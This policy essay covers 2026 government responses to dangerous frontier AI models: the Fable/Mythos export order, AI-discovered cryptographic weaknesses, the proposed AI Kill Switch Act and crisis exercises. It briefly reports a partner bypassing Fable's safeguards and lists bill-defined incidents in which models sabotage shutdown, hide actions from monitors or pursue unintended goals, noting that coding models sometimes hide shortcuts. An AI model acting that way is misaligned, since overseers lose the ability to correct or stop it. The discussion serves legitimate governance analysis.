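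Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, made a broader complaint in a letter to Bessent published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She wrote that the Treasury had merely held a meeting and asked Anthropic for the model, while the administration was weakening bank supervision. She pointed to a proposed rule under which examiners could act on a security weakness only if it was "likely" to cause material financial harm, and to the loss of nearly a third of the staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps banks find weaknesses. Warren opposes the administration's banking policy in general, but the staff cuts matter here regardless, because a smaller agency can help fewer organisations at the same time.

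### How the government's dispute with Anthropic affected access

Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was fighting the label in court. The dispute did not stop other departments from working with Anthropic in April. The company consulted CISA before the launch, and people familiar with the bank meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed the meeting was unrelated to the dispute. Still, the government was in an awkward position, with one department treating Anthropic as a risk while another asked for its best model.

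The June order is harder to separate from the dispute. Anthropic had released Fable 5 after weeks of tests by the US government, AISI and private evaluators. A few days later, on a Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the same underlying model with some safeguards removed). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for all users within hours.

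David Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models such as GPT-5.5 could also find. It said it had received only verbal evidence. An independent tester could have settled much of the dispute by running the same task on Fable and GPT-5.5 with the same budget.

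Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes two signs that hostility to Anthropic played a part in the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. But Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so its warning is hard to dismiss as an attack on the company. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after less than three weeks and never explained them, according to Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*. The evidence does not settle whether the dispute caused the order, but it shows why a government should publish its test for withdrawing a model before it quarrels with the developer.

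The order also cut off defenders. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to repair software lost access along with everyone else. As Anthropic described it, the ban also covered AISI's testers, most of whom are presumably not American.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and software updates secure. A large quantum computer could break much of the cryptography in use today, so governments have been preparing to replace it with post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematical problems. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024.

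The US government had also set deadlines for adopting quantum-resistant methods. In national security systems (military, intelligence and classified networks), new equipment must use them from 2027 and every system by 2035, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography*. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, that set deadlines for the most important systems in other agencies. Agencies must replace the methods these systems use to agree on secret keys by the end of 2030, and digital signatures, which prove where a message or program came from, by the end of 2031. The previous target was 2035, The Hacker News (2026) reports. The order also covers some contractors and provides for help to critical infrastructure, according to a law firm's summary, *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*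 (2026).

On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published papers that many people later confused with a different discovery. The main result was a faster way for a quantum computer to solve some of the problems behind two of the new cryptographic standards, but it is faster only for keys far larger than anyone uses. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the papers had no practical consequences for today's systems, though they slightly lowered its long-term confidence in the standards' mathematics.

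On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office issued a calmer joint statement, saying they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and naming no affected method. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators to remove several methods it had never approved for their systems, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not say anyone had broken them.

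On Thursday eight large technology companies backed the government's advice. Outside experts urged calm and said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). But they could not have seen the evidence, because the companies and the government were keeping it secret. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, was therefore a useful second source. It confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned methods now in use, but it saw no immediate threat (The Record, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*).

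On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and were withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reports that they also said the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's November papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies brought forward their own switch to the new standards by several years, to the first half of 2027, and promised to finish critical systems sooner. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* adds that they were putting safeguards on their models to stop people using them to attack cryptography.

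### What secrecy cost and what preparation bought

The companies had good reason to withhold their methods, since a criminal who knew which method was weak would know where to look. But for three days nobody explained that there were two separate findings. MeriTalk, for example, presented the NSA's warning as a follow-up to Anthropic's papers. Readers could have concluded that the weakness was in the new standards and that they should delay adopting them, the opposite of what the NSA wanted. The agencies could have prevented this with one sentence saying that the new standards were unaffected. Officials who have to keep a danger secret should ask someone outside the team to read the warning before it is released and say what they would do in response.

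Some of the harm has already happened, because spies can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it years later. A rule of thumb associated with the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows what a faster switch can achieve. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the years until an organisation finishes the switch, and z the years until someone can break the old method. Some of the data it sends before the switch will become readable too early if

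x + y > z.

Suppose medical records must stay secret for 10 years, switching to new encryption takes 4 years, and an attack that can break the old encryption is 8 years away. Records sent just before the switch is complete will be readable 6 years too soon. Finishing the switch in six months reduces that gap to 2.5 years. If AI brings the attack forward to 5 years from now, the gap grows to 5.5 years even with the faster switch. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology points out in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* that nothing can protect data that spies have already copied.

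The NSA could give detailed instructions at once because approved standards for the replacement already existed. Without them, it could only have warned people about the risk. It told operators to list where they used the old methods, require the new ones in purchasing contracts, and plan to replace equipment they could not update. For systems that could not yet be upgraded, it suggested larger keys as a stopgap, or isolating and monitoring the systems.

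Governments had made these preparations mainly because of quantum computers, but the preparations worked just as well for a danger from AI. A list of every place where an organisation uses cryptography is useful however a weakness is found. There was less preparation outside the federal government. The joint statement promised banks, hospitals and energy companies closer contact but gave them no timetable or technical requirements, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

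| | Mythos Preview, April | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Cryptographic weaknesses, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | About ten weeks, from the reported private warnings to the public release of a similar model | None, since Fable 5 was already on sale | Unknown, because the companies withheld the dates |
| Who decided | Anthropic, after consulting officials | The commerce secretary | The companies and US agencies together |
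| Legal basis | None; Anthropic acted voluntarily | Export control law, with doubts about whether it applied | Existing rules for national security systems; advice for most others |
| What people had prepared | Anthropic's contacts with CISA and a list of partners | Tests of the safeguards; a type of order already used for computer chips | Standards, migration deadlines and the June order |
| What they improvised | Which banks to warn, what to tell them, and any follow-up | The threshold for withdrawing a model, and the evidence | How much to tell the public, and when |

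### Powers to restrict a model now

The June order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Export law covers technology and information as well as goods, and it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

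It is doubtful whether the law covers people who use a model over the internet. The weights never leave the developer's computers, and export controls have not traditionally applied to foreign customers of American online software. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. An essay in the Harvard Law Review raises a similar problem, which is that the letter required a licence for the models themselves without identifying any controlled information that they had released.

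Even if the legal basis is sound, export control is the wrong tool for most emergencies. The order worked as a shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that checked its customers' passports could have kept serving all Americans, including criminals. The process also had few safeguards against mistakes. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

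The European Union has a more direct power. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that refuses. But this power is better suited to a formal investigation than to an emergency that needs a response within hours.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require large developers to be able to stop a model, cut off particular users or shut it down completely. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company sells access to them and earns at least $500 million a year from them. After a "covered incident", the secretary of homeland security could order the developer to take proportionate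 action. The developer, not the government, would carry out the order.

Outside structured tests, four kinds of event count as covered incidents:

1. A model sabotages or interferes with an instruction to shut it down.
2. A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage.
3. A model hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
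4. A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's list is too narrow for a capability jump. The secretary must determine that an incident *has occurred*, so finding that a model could break into banks would not be enough. The bill would probably not have authorised the June order, because bypassing Fable's safeguards had not killed anyone or caused $100 million of damage. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the power covers systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the bill's text is narrower.

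In other ways the list is too broad. The third and fourth kinds of event have no minimum level of harm, so a coding model that hid one small shortcut from a monitor might count. Models do such things often enough that a secretary who wanted to restrict a particular company could probably find an incident to cite.

The bill also does not cover models that a company uses only internally, because it applies to technology that the company makes available to others. It might not have covered the research model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. The secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could perhaps use an update to close this gap.

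A developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. These rules favour speed, which is reasonable in an emergency. But the order has no expiry date, so a developer with a weak case for urgency could wait months for a judge while its model stayed off.

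A developer that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. It is easy to see whether a public model is still running, so the fine does not need to be many times the gain from disobeying to deter a developer. But a developer that earned more than $20 million a day from the model could still afford to ignore the order for a while, unless a court intervened.

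Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use the power quickly enough, and that companies might do no more than meet its minimum standard. The first objection has some force, because CISA, which would run the scheme, has lost nearly a third of its staff. But Anthropic disabled two models within hours in June, so the delay would come mainly from officials deciding whether to act, which they can practise. Reason also reports concerns that the bill was a hasty reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. The text is unlikely to have been, since the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

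Lieu said in August that he wanted the bill passed by the end of the year. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Limits to set in advance

A government that can switch off a model can also use that power to punish a company or favour its rivals. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that legislators should limit emergency powers over AI before anyone is tempted to abuse them. It mainly worries about American state governors, whose emergency powers often cover any "man-made" disaster and may let them seize property or suspend other laws. During COVID-19, several states restricted such powers only after governors had used them and the argument had become partisan.

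Cato proposes that declaring an emergency should require findings from a technical body independent of the company involved. The emergency should lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal should require new evidence and a new vote. The law should also list which emergency powers apply to AI. The June export order would have met almost none of these requirements. It lasted about 19 days, so under a 14-day rule Congress would have had to vote on it, and the Commerce Department would have had to explain its reasons.

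Waiting for an independent finding could delay a restriction past the first few days, when it does the most good. A government could instead let a minister impose a restriction alone for 72 hours, then require an independent finding to extend it. If the evidence has to stay secret, judges or legislators with security clearances could examine it. In the cryptography case, another government's experts confirmed the finding without publishing it, which shows that confidential review is practical.

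Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations, which lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament has not approved them. Officials could check now whether such regulations could restrict an AI model, and what evidence ministers would need to make them.

Time limits on emergency powers work less well when the danger lasts. A model that can help make a biological weapon will be just as dangerous after a 30-day order expires. Emergency powers should therefore give the government time to use an ordinary legal process, such as a hearing on whether the model can return to sale with better safeguards. The government needs to have that process ready in advance.

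### Crisis exercises

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* cites an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have been working through scenarios in which an AI system damages banks, telecommunications, power or water. They also discussed how to educate Congress afterwards. OpenAI confirmed that it runs such exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. The exercises may help the companies respond, but a company will naturally rehearse its own decisions and protect its own interests, and it can't rehearse a minister's decision to overrule it.

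Governments have done less publicly known work on AI. In June 2024 CISA held a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an invented crisis, with more than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies. Models have become far better at hacking since then, so the exercise needs repeating with harder scenarios. Officials also have to act on the results. Britain rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in 2016 but had not carried out many of the recommendations when COVID-19 arrived.

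A useful exercise tests whether people can make decisions with the information and authority they would really have. The events of 2026 suggest several things to include:

- **A bad time to call.** Start without notice on a Friday evening, with one senior person unreachable. Measure how long it takes to get someone who can restrict access at the developer on the phone with someone who can order it.
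- **Conflicting evidence.** Give the players two accounts of the same jailbreak and see whether they ask for a test that would settle the matter. Some exercises should be false alarms, so that players also practise standing down.
- **A costly shutdown.** Tell them an hour after the order that a hospital depends on the model.
- **A secret they must keep.** Have them write a public warning without revealing the flaw, then ask outsiders what they would do after reading it.
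- **An ending.** Continue until the players have decided what evidence would let the model return to sale.

The organisers of the exercise should record how long each step takes, as well as participants' opinions. If a warning to hospitals needs five people's approval in turn and each takes four hours, it will go out after 20 hours, by which time attackers may already have a working exploit. Officials could let one duty officer send the first warning, then run the exercise again to see how many hours this saves.
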